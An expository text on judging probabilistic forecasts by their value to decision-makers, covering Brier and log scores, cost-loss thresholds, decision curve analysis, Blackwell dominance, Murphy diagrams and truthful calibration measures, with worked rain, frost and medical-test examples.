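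Over many days, a better score can help some users and harm others. Suppose a service forecasts rain for 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. Its old model gives a 10% chance of rain on 60 days and 60% on the other 40. Its new model gives 12% on 75 days and 84% on the other 25. Both models are calibrated, and the Brier score improves from 0.150 to 0.113.

A user with a threshold of 40% who follows the old model acts on 40 days. He wastes 16 precautions and is unprepared on 6 wet days, so his loss is 16 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.6 = 10. With the new model he wastes 4 precautions and is unprepared on 9 wet days, for a loss of 7. Repeating the calculation at other thresholds gives this table:

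| Action threshold | Loss over 100 days, old model | Loss over 100 days, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| 20% | 8 | 8 |
| 40% | 10 | 7 |
| 70% | 9 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 3 | 3 |

Users with thresholds below 10% take the precaution every day with either model, and users above 84% never take it, so the new model changes nothing for them. Users between 20% and 84% gain from the new model, while those between 10% and 20% lose. At 15%, for instance, the new model spares a user 12 needless precautions but leaves him unprepared on three more wet days, which together are worse for him than the 12 precautions.

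If you plot each model's average loss per day against the threshold, twice the area between the two curves equals the difference in Brier score. Users with thresholds above 20% account for a fall of 0.0384 in the score, and those with thresholds below 20% account for a rise of 0.0012. The rise is small, but the users it affects are worse off. Most of the real cost-loss ratios that Richardson collected are below 10%, where this upgrade would have no effect. Similarly, the gardener's signal B had better Brier and log scores than signal C but was worth nothing to her.

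### Value curves in weather forecasting

Weather services plot a closely related curve, which they call *potential economic value*. For a user with a given cost-loss ratio, it is

V = (E_climate − E_forecast) / (E_climate − E_perfect)

where each E is the user's average expense. E_climate is the expense of the better of two fixed policies, always taking the precaution or never taking it, for someone who knows only the base rate. A value of 1 means that the forecasts are as useful as perfect ones, and 0 means that they are no better than the fixed policy.

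Suppose a user in the rain example loses 1 on each unprotected wet day and pays 0.4 for each day of precautions. Over the 100 days, never acting costs him 30, always acting costs 40, and acting on perfect forecasts would cost 12. With the old model he spends 16 on precautions and loses 6 on unprotected wet days, for a total of 22, so V is (30 − 22)/(30 − 12), or 0.44. With the new model his total is 19 and V is 0.61.

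For yes/no forecasts, Richardson shows that V is highest for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Without a forecast, that user would do equally well by always acting or never acting.

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, plotted these curves for the high-resolution and ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The high-resolution forecast is a single detailed run of the weather model. The ensemble is a set of runs, and the share of runs in which an event occurs is used as its probability. The event was more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014, forecast four and six days ahead. The high-resolution forecast had no value over climatology (the base rate alone) for users with high or low cost-loss ratios. The ensemble had more value at every ratio and was useful to a much wider range of users.

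A single run has this weakness because it gives only a yes or a no. Either answer is sometimes wrong, so users with a cheap enough precaution should take it even after a "no", and users with an expensive enough one should not take it even after a "yes". A yes/no forecast therefore helps only users whose ratio lies between the frequency of rain after a "no" and the frequency after a "yes". Palmer and Richardson add that using the single forecast's typical past errors to turn it into probabilities can improve it, although the ensemble still does better at these ranges.

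Curves like these can also explain a low overall score. The Brier *skill* score is the proportion by which forecasts reduce the Brier score obtained by always forecasting the base rate. If users are spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios, it also equals their total saving as a fraction of what perfect forecasts would save them. Richardson's example is rain of more than 20 mm in a day, which occurs about 2% of the time. The ensemble's skill score five days ahead was only 0.06, yet its value reached about 0.6 for some users with low ratios. The skill score is low because, in an even spread, most users have ratios too high for such a rare event to matter to them. When the ensemble's resolution was upgraded, all the users Richardson examined benefited, but those with cost-loss ratios of a few per cent gained much more than those with ratios of 25%.

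### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers use *decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed because measures of accuracy do not address clinical consequences. It plots net benefit against the threshold:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, a true positive is an ill patient whom the doctor treats, and a false positive is a healthy patient whom the doctor treats. The last factor is the threshold risk expressed as odds. A doctor who treats at a 5% risk accepts 19 needless treatments to catch one case, so each needless treatment counts 1/19 as much as a case caught.

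*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives an example of two tests for a disease that 20% of patients have. The sensitive test detects 95% of ill patients and clears 50% of healthy ones. The specific test detects 50% of ill patients and clears 95% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, the sensitive test finds 190 of the 200 who are ill and gives 400 false alarms, so at a 5% threshold its net benefit is 190 − 400/19 = 169 per thousand. The specific test finds 100 and gives 40 false alarms, so its net benefit is 100 − 40/19 = 98 per thousand.

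| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 5% threshold | 10% threshold | 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 158 | 111 | 0 |
| Specific test | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| Sensitive test | 169 | 146 | 90 |

A test should be compared with the best policy that uses no test. At 5% that policy is to treat everybody, and the sensitive test's gain over it is equivalent to catching 11 more cases per thousand people with no extra false alarms. The two tests tie at 20%, and above that the specific test is better.

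At any threshold t, net benefit equals the base rate minus (average threshold loss)/(1 − t), so ranking forecasts by net benefit or by threshold loss gives the same order.

### The dispute over which score to report

Assel and colleagues use this example against the Brier score. They describe a disease that is fatal if missed and easy to cure if caught, such as an aggressive infection that responds to antibiotics. Doctors should clearly use a low threshold and the sensitive test. Yet the specific test has the better Brier score (0.117 against 0.139) when each result is read as the frequency of disease among patients with that result. They found similar reversals for miscalibrated models. A model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (158 against 148 per thousand). They conclude that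 nobody should use the Brier score to decide whether to adopt a test or which of two tests to prefer.

Schervish's theorem explains the reversal between the two tests. The Brier score puts four times as much weight on thresholds above 20%, where the specific test is better, as on thresholds below it. Almost all of that weight is irrelevant to a doctor whose threshold is 5%.

Some of their other comparisons are less convincing. They score a policy of treating everybody as if it were a forecast of 100% for every patient, which gives it a poor Brier score of 0.8. But a doctor with a 5% threshold would also treat everybody on a constant forecast of 20%, the base rate, and that forecast scores 0.16. Their figure of 98 for the specific test also assumes that doctors withhold treatment after every negative result. About 12% of patients with a negative result are ill, so a doctor with a 5% threshold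 should treat them anyway. The specific test is useless to her, but it does harm only if she withholds treatment because of a negative result.

The critique is also narrower than its title suggests. Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score for clinical decisions, and they cite published studies that used it to recommend prediction models. They accept that it measures the overall quality of predictions, and they say they have used it themselves in the early stages of developing models.

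Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, accept that the full Brier score covers thresholds no clinician would use. Their remedy is to restrict it to a plausible range, from a to b. Move every forecast below a up to a and every forecast above b down to b, and call the result p\*. Do the same to the outcomes, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b, and call the result y\*. Then

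average threshold loss from a to b = [mean of (y − p\*)² − mean of (y − y\*)²] / (2(b − a))

(The formula in their paper lacks the 2, which does not affect rankings.) In the rain example, with thresholds from 10% to 20%, the old model's two means are 0.2140 and 0.1990. Dividing their difference, 0.0150, by 0.2 gives an average loss of 0.075 a day. The new model's average loss is 0.081, so the old model is better for these users, although its full Brier score is much worse.

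When Flores and colleagues repeated the comparisons in Assel's paper, the restricted score's rankings closely followed those of net benefit at 5%. They also applied the score to a real disagreement over when to prescribe the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer. Different authorities have set the risk threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of which they had trained to do well around 2%. This model had the worst Brier score over the whole scale, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best restricted score between 1.66% and 3%, with losses about 18% lower than the others'. They report that it still scores best after moderate changes to the two limits.

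The remaining dispute is whether to average net benefit itself over a range of thresholds. Flores and colleagues object that its unit changes with the threshold. Net benefit counts each case caught as 1, but the gain from catching a case is the loss it prevents minus the harm of treatment, and that harm is greater for patients with higher thresholds. The changing unit makes little practical difference for thresholds between 5% and 20%, since dividing by 1 − t multiplies the loss by between 1.05 and 1.25. It would matter a lot for thresholds between 20% and 80%.

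When there is a single known threshold, the two camps no longer disagree, and net benefit is easier to explain to a doctor. Both approaches also require assumptions about benefit and harm. Assel and colleagues assume that treatment does not help or harm some patients much more than others, apart from differences in patients' preferences. Flores and colleagues assume that the harm from a missed case stays the same across the range.

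Few machine-learning researchers report either measure, according to the same paper. Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and record how they evaluated yes/no classifiers. At the two general conferences, more than half of the relevant papers reported accuracy, the share of cases on the right side of a cut-off. With the cut-off at 50%, accuracy measures the threshold loss of a user for whom both kinds of error are equally bad. Fewer than 15% of papers reported proper scores.

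At the third conference, on health, the favourite metric was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC suits someone who will treat the highest-risk patients but doesn't yet know how many can be treated. It is a strange choice for individual treatment decisions. The statistician David Hand showed that the AUC of a calibrated model reflects a weighted average of threshold losses, with weights set by how often the model issues each probability. Two models therefore get different weights, even if the same doctor will use both.

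### Rankings that change with the score

The effect of choosing one proper score over another depends on the forecasters. Researchers who compared the Brier, log and spherical scores (the last has most weight near 50%) often found that the rankings hardly changed. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found much larger changes among members of the public forecasting world events. Among ten people who had all answered the same 21 questions, the rank correlation between the Brier and log scores was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. One forecaster rose from fourth on the Brier score to first on the log score, and another fell from third to last because of extreme forecasts that turned out wrong.

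Another score put most of its weight around a threshold of 75%. The forecaster who ranked first on that score ranked sixth on the Brier score. With ten people and 21 questions, luck accounts for some of the difference in rankings, and several of the Brier scores were almost tied. Even so, an organisation that picked the best forecaster from this group would have chosen a different person under each score.

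The 75% score came from a family that gives each threshold t the weight w(t) = t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1). Setting both α and β to 1 gives equal weights, as in the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. If α is larger than β, high thresholds get most of the weight.

It is easy to put the weight on the wrong end of the scale. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this family to the probability of success reported by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. One version uses α = 2 and β = 4, which puts most of the weight on low thresholds. With the threshold losses defined above, the penalty for reporting 0% and succeeding is then twice the penalty for reporting 100% and failing, because a missed event is the worse error for users with low thresholds. Merkle and Steyvers interpret such weights the same way. The 2026 paper, however,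 links this choice to catching agents that predict success and then fail, the error these weights penalize less. An operator who lets an agent continue unsupervised only when success is at least 90% likely needs a score with its weight on high thresholds.

### A score built from one decision

If the forecasts serve one known decision, the evaluator can build a score directly from it. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for any kind of decision. The evaluator writes down the loss from each action under each outcome, finds the action that would be best if the forecast were right, and scores the forecast by the loss from that action once the outcome is known. The resulting score is always proper.

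They apply the recipe to dividing a fixed stock of medical supplies, such as ventilators, between regions. Suppose a forecast puts average need at 1 unit in one region and 4 in another, and that under the forecast's assumptions the best policy is to divide the stock in the same proportion. With 10 units, the regions get 2 and 8. If their actual needs are 1 and 10, the second region is short by 2. Someone who knew the needs in advance would have sent 1 and 9, leaving it short by only 1. The forecast's *allocation score* is the difference, 1, which is the shortage that a better forecast could have prevented. With only 5 units in stock, the regions would get 1 and 4 and be short by 6 in total. The score would be 0, because no other division would leave a smaller shortage.

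A second forecast that doubled both expected needs would lead to the same division and get the same allocation score, although most accuracy scores would rate the two forecasts differently. Only the need in one place relative to the other matters, as with the nursery's fixed number of covers. The allocation score would therefore be a poor guide for an official deciding how many ventilators to buy.

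Gerding and colleagues scored forecasts of US hospital admissions for COVID-19 around the Omicron wave, which peaked in January 2022, by how well they would guide the allocation of limited supplies. This could rank forecasting models substantially differently from the weighted interval score, a standard measure of accuracy. The allocation decisions were hypothetical, so the result shows that the choice of score matters, but not that any hospital would have done better. The method also assumes that supplies meet needs without changing them, so it doesn't apply to vaccines.

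When the losses are too complicated to write down, an evaluator can try to estimate the weights from past results. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, trained a neural network to reweight a proper score until it agreed with the profits or losses from the final task. Their experiments used forecasts of quantities, such as demand for a product. They also proved that, for some pairs of scores, no adjustment of the kind they allow gives a perfect match.

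### When the threshold is known only roughly

Few users can name their threshold exactly, but many can give a range. The simplest approach is to plot both models' losses over that range. If the same model has the lower loss throughout, the user can choose it without knowing the exact threshold.

If the curves cross inside the range, the user needs to know only which side of the crossing her threshold is on. In the rain example, the curves cross at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She can ask whether being unprepared on one wet day is more or less than four times as bad as one needless precaution. If it is more, her threshold is below 20% and the old model is better for her. Answering this question is easier than naming a threshold directly.

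If she still can't tell, or if she is choosing for people whose thresholds differ, she can average over the range with the restricted Brier score, which treats every threshold in the range as equally likely. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* offers a method for people who consider some thresholds more likely than others. That method averages net benefit, so it has the changing unit that Flores and colleagues object to.

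The range of thresholds should depend on the harms and benefits of the decision. Flores and colleagues recommend setting the lower limit where the harms of treatment would outweigh any realistic benefit, and the upper limit where no patient would insist on so much certainty before acting. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tests thresholds from 5% to 20%, partly because these are higher than the usual rate of bleeding after the operation, 0.8% to 3.5%. The base rate is a poor reason for a lower limit, because one of the study's intended interventions is closer observation, which could be worthwhile at a risk of 2% if it is cheap enough. The model might then be most useful for identifying patients who don't need closer observation. It is also better to fix the range before looking at the curves, since almost any model will look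 good at some threshold.

### Telling a real gain from noise near the threshold

An overall score uses every case, but a user with one threshold learns about the difference between two models only from the cases they put on opposite sides of it. In all other cases she would make the same decision with either model, so her loss would be the same. A difference in Brier score may therefore be well established while the gain at her threshold is still uncertain.

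Suppose the gardener has records of two frost models over 1,000 nights. Their forecasts fall on opposite sides of her 20% threshold on only 50 nights, with the new model's above it each time. Frost came on 14 of the 50, so covering on those nights, as the new model implied, would have saved her 14 × 8 − 36 × 2 = 40. But she would have broken even with 10 frosts, and if the true chance of frost on such nights were exactly 20%, 14 or more would still occur about one time in nine. If there were 140 frosts in 500 such nights, which is the same rate, luck would be a very unlikely explanation for the saving.

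When the models disagree in both directions, she should check the two groups of nights separately. Frost should occur on more than 20% of the nights when only the new model's forecast calls for covering, and on less than 20% of the nights when only the old model's does.

The bootstrap is the usual tool for putting a margin of error on the total. It involves drawing 1,000 nights at random from the record, allowing repeats and keeping both models' forecasts for each night together, then calculating the difference in loss. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference varies. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* recommends bootstrap intervals for Brier scores and comparing models only on the same population. Both recommendations also apply to losses at a single threshold. The bootstrap is unreliable when the models disagree on only a handful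 of nights, because it can only resample the few outcomes recorded on those nights.

Testing a model on its training data can also produce false gains. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) reports simulations in which repeated tenfold cross-validation was the best correction. The analyst divides the data into tenths, fits the model on nine of them, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every tenth has been the test set. The analyst then repeats the whole procedure with new divisions.

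If too few cases fall near the threshold, the evaluator can look for more. When finding out the outcome is expensive, as with a biopsy, it makes sense to spend the money on cases where the models disagree about what to do. The evaluator can also widen the range of thresholds. This makes the restricted Brier score more precise because it draws on more cases, but part of the score then applies to users with other thresholds.

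A gain can be worth acting on even if it isn't statistically significant. Vickers and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* that such decisions should account for sampling error through the probability of benefit and the value of information. If the gardener can switch models for free and has no other evidence, she should switch, because 14 frosts in 50 nights is still her best guide. If switching is expensive, she can first treat another season of records as a signal and work out its value.

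## Judging a forecast that many or unknown users will rely on

A national weather service can't ask every user what threshold they act on. Before it replaces one forecast with another, it would like to know that the change will leave no user worse off. Occasionally it can be sure of that, but most new forecasts help some users and harm others.

### When one source is better for every user

In papers of 1951 and 1953, the mathematician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every rational user, whatever decision she faces, if and only if someone with only the first source could reproduce the second by adding noise.

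The gardener's two frost sensors are an example. Both beep before 60% of frosts, but the good one also beeps on 10% of frost-free evenings and the cheap one on 30%. Suppose she owns the good sensor and, at random, ignores 16% of its beeps and pretends to hear a beep on 24% of silent evenings. She now "hears" a beep before 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 60% of frosts, and on 0.1 × 0.84 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 30% of frost-free evenings. These are the cheap sensor's rates, so she can achieve anything the cheap sensor's owner can.

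In symbols, let F(k|s) be the probability that source F gives signal k when the state of the world is s (here, frost or no frost), and define G(j|s) in the same way. F ranks at least as high as G in the *Blackwell order* if there are probabilities M(j|k), adding up to 1 over j for each k, such that

G(j|s) = Σₖ M(j|k) F(k|s) for every j and s

M is the noise. It can't depend on s, because the person adding it doesn't know whether frost is coming. In the example, M(beep|beep) is 0.84 and M(beep|silence) is 0.24.

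The tampering argument proves the easy half of the theorem. The harder half is that if no such M exists, G is worth more than F for at least one decision.

Suppose frost comes on 10% of nights. One sensor beeps before half of all frosts and never before a frost-free night. Another beeps before every frost and also before half of the frost-free nights. The gardener's usual threshold is 20%. A neighbour grows the same crop, but his covers cost 0.3 to use, so his threshold is 3%.

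| | Sensor with no false alarms | Sensor with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of frost after a beep | 100% | 18.2% |
| Chance of frost after silence | 5.3% | 0% |
| Value per night to the gardener | 0.4 | 0 |
| Value per night to the neighbour | 0 | 0.135 |

Each sensor is useless to one of the users. Adding noise to either sensor's signal could not reproduce the other's, because a beep from the first proves that frost is coming and silence from the second proves that it isn't.

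Most pairs of sources are like this, because the better source has to be at least as good at every threshold. If the forecasts are calibrated, comparing the two sources' lowest and highest forecasts is a quick way to spot many of these pairs. Adding noise mixes together nights that had different forecasts, so each of the worse source's forecasts is an average of the better source's. The better source's forecasts must therefore go at least as low and at least as high. In the earlier rain example, the old model's forecasts went down to 10% and the new model's only to 12%, so the new model can't be better for everyone.

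Holzmann and Eulert proved that if two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the forecasts of the better-informed one are at least as good under any proper score (recounted in Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015, *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*). Upgrades rarely meet these conditions, since real models use their data imperfectly and a new model often drops some of the old one's inputs. A service can come closer to meeting them by feeding the old model's forecast into the new one. It could also publish both forecasts, because a user who knows how to interpret the pair can't do worse than with either alone.

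### Checking forecasts already issued

One can compare forecasters on their past forecasts by plotting each one's average threshold loss against the threshold. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a *Murphy diagram*, after Allan Murphy. One forecaster *dominates* another if their curve is never above the other's. Because every proper score is a weighted sum of threshold losses, the dominant forecaster does at least as well on every proper score.

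The diagram shows the losses of users who take each forecast at face value, whereas Blackwell's test assumes that users know what each signal really means. If both forecasts of a yes/no event are calibrated, the two tests agree. If one is miscalibrated, a user who could correct it might lose less than its curve shows.

The check needs only a finite number of comparisons. In any one case, two forecasts lead to different losses only for users whose thresholds lie between the two probabilities. The curves are therefore straight lines between neighboring issued probabilities, so we only need to compare them at each issued probability and just below it.

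Ehm and colleagues ran the check on the ten forecasters from Merkle and Steyvers's comparison of scores. The data are artificial but mimic a survey that asked the public to forecast world events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. One of the ten had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each beat all the rest at some other thresholds.

Dominance does occur in real data. The same paper compares two sets of probabilities that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and one from a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Over 186 quarters from late 1968 to mid-2014, the professionals had lower losses at every threshold, partly because they had seen economic news from the quarter itself. But their lead exceeded the margin of error only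 at low thresholds, so the evidence favoring the survey is good for users with cheap precautions and weaker for the rest.

A crossing can also be due to luck. For a forecast of a quantity such as inflation, the threshold is the level at which a user would switch actions. In annual inflation forecasts over 129 quarters, professionals did better at low thresholds and a survey of consumers did better at high ones. The margin of error for the difference included zero at every threshold, even though the crossing looks prominent on the plot.

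Some weather forecasts come close to dominance. ECMWF's ensemble beat its single run at every cost-loss ratio in Palmer and Richardson's comparison, but there can be exceptions at shorter range. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather and ocean agency, reports that most users gained more from its ensemble than from a single run even 24 hours ahead. The exceptions were users whose loss was two to five times the cost of their precaution, so their thresholds for acting were between 20% and 50%.

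These checks are much harder when there are more than two outcomes, such as several diseases. Every decision about a yes/no event can be reduced to thresholds on one scale, but Ehm and colleagues conclude from earlier mathematical results that no similar reduction seems feasible for three or more outcomes.

### How much a Brier score reveals about value

Allan Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer showed in 1987 that a forecast can become more accurate but less valuable to a particular user. They studied a very simple forecasting system in the cost-loss setting and found that describing its quality took two numbers. A Brier score is only one number, so forecasts with the same score can differ in value to a user. They called this range of possible values an *accuracy/value envelope*. Richardson gives a similar explanation for yes/no forecasts. Their value depends on the hit rate (the share of events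 that the forecast warned of) and the false-alarm rate (the share of non-events for which it gave a warning), which can vary independently.

Forecasts with the same Brier score can differ widely in value to the gardener. Signal B, which scores 0.0836, was worth nothing to her, but another calibrated forecast that issues only two probabilities and has the same score could be worth as much as 0.14 a night. It would give a probability of about 33% on 11 nights in 100 and about 7% on the others.

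A low enough Brier score guarantees that a calibrated forecast is worth something to a user who acts only when the probability exceeds 20%. If the base rate is 10%, always forecasting it scores 0.09, and a calibrated forecast improves on that score by the variance of its probabilities. That variance is at most 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.01 if the forecast never goes above 20%, so a calibrated forecast that scores below 0.08 must sometimes go above 20%.

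The same reasoning works for other users. If b is the base rate and v is the variance of a calibrated forecast's probabilities, the forecast is sure to be worth something to everyone with a threshold between b − v/(1 − b) and b + v/b. For signal B's score, this range is about 9.3% to 16.4%. Users outside it may gain too, but they can't tell from the score. When the improvement over the base rate is small, the only users who can be sure of gaining are therefore those with thresholds near the base rate, who could hardly decide without a forecast.

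### What calibration guarantees to someone who trusts the forecast

Most people act on a forecast without checking the forecaster's record. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) ask what would protect such people from doing worse than if they had known only the base rate.

A forecast with a better Brier score can still lead a user to worse decisions. In their example, scaled here to 100 rounds, an event happens in 50 of them. A forecaster says either 0% or 100% each time and is right in 80 rounds, with his mistakes split equally between the two forecasts. His Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A user has to bet in each round. Betting on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, and betting against it has the opposite payoffs, so she should bet on the event whenever its probability is above 10%. If she knew only the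 base rate, she would bet on it every time and win 40 in total. If she trusts the forecaster, she wins only 30, because she bets against the event whenever he says 0%, and it happens in a fifth of those rounds.

Had he said 20% and 80% instead, she would have bet on the event every time and won 40. His overconfidence costs her money. Switching to another score doesn't solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any bounded proper score, forecasts can score as well as the base rate while some users do substantially worse by following them.

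Calibration does protect her. For each probability the forecaster used, there may be a gap between the number of events he implied and the number that happened. The sum of these gaps is his *calibration error*. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if a user's payoffs always lie between −1 and 1, her total from following the forecasts can fall short of her total from using the base rate by at most four times this error. In the betting example the error is 20, because he implied ten events too few with his "0%" forecasts and ten too many with his "100%" forecasts, so the limit is 80. Her actual shortfall was 10, well below the limit, but the limit falls to zero when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

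Calibration guarantees only that users will do at least as well, on average, by following the forecast as by relying on the base rate. Both rain models in the earlier example were calibrated, yet switching from the old one to the new one made users with a 15% threshold worse off. A service that has shown that its new model is calibrated can tell readers that it is safe to follow, but not that everyone will gain from the switch.

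### Weaker guarantees aimed at decisions

Calibration demands more than users need. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says slightly more than 50% before wet days and slightly less before dry ones, varying the tiny difference so that he never repeats a probability. Each probability is then compared with a single day, when it either rained or didn't, so his calibration error is about half the number of days. Yet nobody who relies on him is worse off than with a constant forecast of 50%.

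Kleinberg and colleagues propose measuring harm to users directly with *U-calibration error*, the most that any user with payoffs between −1 and 1 would lose by following the forecasts instead of the base rate. An evaluator can estimate it to within a factor of two by checking only users whose decisions depend on a single threshold. They also give a forecasting method whose expected error grows only with the square root of the number of forecasts, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to make forecasting hard. No method can guarantee that for ordinary calibration error. A low U-calibration error means the forecasts do users little harm, but they may not help either, since always forecasting the true base rate would give an error of zero.

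When there are many possible outcomes, even checking calibration becomes impractical. A skin-disease model gives a probability to each of several conditions, and one would need enough patients for every combination of probabilities it might issue. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore check only the differences that could affect a decision. They call a forecast *decision calibrated* for a set of users if, for each of them,

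average of ℓ(Ŷ, a) = average of ℓ(Y, a)

Here a is the action that a user chooses after reading the forecast, and ℓ is her loss. Y is the actual outcome, and Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn at random from the forecast's probabilities. The left side is the loss she expects, and the right side is the loss she incurs. The full definition also requires these two losses to match when she uses the decision rule of any other user in the set.

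Whether a forecast is decision calibrated depends on who uses it. Suppose a frost forecast says 5% on half the nights and 15% on the rest, but the true frequencies are 15% on the first group and 5% on the second. The gardener, with her 20% threshold, leaves her seedlings bare every night. She expects to lose 1 a night on average, and she does, so the forecast is decision calibrated if she is the only user. But someone with a 10% threshold would take precautions only on the nights when frost is less likely.

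A decision-calibrated forecast guarantees that users in the set can't do better by switching to another member's decision rule, and that they know their average loss in advance. The second guarantee is useful to a hospital that may never learn what happened to some of its patients. Zhao and colleagues stress that both guarantees concern averages, so a doctor can't promise them to an individual patient. The definition also assumes that the user acts on the forecast alone, which leaves out a doctor who combines it with her own examination.

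Their method for achieving decision calibration finds the grouping of cases by chosen action that has the largest average gaps between forecasts and outcomes. It then shifts the forecasts in each group to close those gaps, and repeats the process. The data needed grows manageably with the number of outcomes and actions, provided users choose between a limited number of actions.

Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on a model that sorted images of skin lesions into seven conditions with about 90% accuracy. In an illustrative choice between treating and not treating, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the model's probabilities implied. After the correction, the two almost matched. In a broader test with 500 randomly generated loss functions, the gap between expected and actual loss clearly shrank, but the actual loss fell only slightly. The correction mostly gave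 users a better idea of what losses to expect, and the test is much weaker evidence that they would make better decisions.

### Whether these measures reward honest forecasts

A service that ranks forecasters by a calibration measure gives them a reason to improve their rank, and they may do so dishonestly. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports them exactly never uses the same number twice, so the observed frequency for each number is either 0% or 100%, and his average calibration error is at least one third. If he says 50% every time, his error shrinks towards zero as the record grows. Hartline, Hu and Wu prove that, on every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all of a forecaster's numbers with their average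 never increases his error.

U-calibration has a related weakness, according to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025). It can reward a forecaster for exaggerating his uncertainty. Suppose he knows that the chance of rain is 25% on 500 days and 75% on another 500. If he forecasts those chances and it happens to rain on 135 of the "25%" days, a user with a threshold of 26% would have done slightly better with the base rate, so his error is above zero. If he forecasts 40% and 60% instead, rain would have to be far more common on the drier days before any user did worse than with the base rate, so his error will almost certainly be zero. But users with thresholds between 25% and 40% now take precautions on days when the chance of rain is too low to justify them, so the forecasts that score better on this measure are less useful.

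Qiao and Zhao also prove that no calibration measure can give low errors to correct forecasts, limit every user's loss and reward honesty in all circumstances. The difficulty arises because a tiny change in a forecast can flip a user's decision. Suppose half of all days are wet, and a forecaster gives a 49.9% chance of rain before every wet day and 50.1% before every dry one. These forecasts are almost the same as a calibrated 50%, but a user who prepares for rain only when the forecast is above 50% gets every day wrong.

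Their partial remedy is *step calibration*. For each cut-off, it sums the outcomes minus the forecasts over all cases with a forecast at or below that cut-off. The error is the largest of these sums in absolute value. A version that averages this error over random subsets of the record still limits every user's loss. It also comes close to rewarding honesty if the true probabilities vary with a little random noise, which makes it unlikely that many forecasts exactly equal a user's threshold.

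Hartline and colleagues instead chose a measure that encourages honest forecasts. It divides the forecasts into two groups at a cut-off, adds up forecast minus outcome within each group, squares the totals, and averages the result over all cut-offs. If outcomes are independent, the measure's expected value is the forecaster's true error plus a term for chance variation that forecasters can't influence, so they can't expect to gain by lying. But the measure changes only slightly when forecasts change slightly, so a good score doesn't guarantee a small loss for the user with the 50% threshold.

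An evaluator can reward forecasters with a proper score, such as the Brier or log score, which gives them an incentive to report what they believe. Neither score measures calibration, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts usually get a penalty. It therefore seems sensible to rank forecasters by a proper score and use calibration measures to find what is wrong with a forecast.

### Two weather models with similar scores

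In late 2025, researchers tested how much these distinctions matter for real weather forecasts. They compared the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with Arches, a model that learned from past weather data. Each model produced sets of 50 forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The researchers invented three decision-makers, one protecting crops from frost, one protecting people from heat, and one committing wind farms to supply power. For each forecast, they picked the action with the lowest expected cost, then calculated what it would have cost in the weather that followed.

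The two models' temperature forecasts for 15 days ahead were about equally good on standard measures, including the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. In the frost results, however, Arches led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, but up to 11% higher for crops that mild cold can damage. Which model did better also depended on the price of protection relative to the crop.

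Arches was better at the highest temperatures in the heat task, with costs up to 9% lower ten days ahead. It also did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. An average over the whole map would have hidden this.

The wind task produced only small differences. Electricity output depends on wind speed over a wide range, and the task penalised errors in a similar way for every action. The researchers suggest that such a decision depends on the whole forecast, much as a general score does, so the rankings differ less. A frost decision depends on a narrow band of temperatures, where two models can perform differently even if they perform equally well on average.

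These results show that rankings can change between similar tasks, but they don't show how much any farmer would save. The researchers assumed the cost functions. The 15% and 11% figures are the extremes from many combinations of crop and price, so a typical difference was smaller. The researchers also scored each model against a different reconstruction of the actual weather, which may account for some of the gaps.

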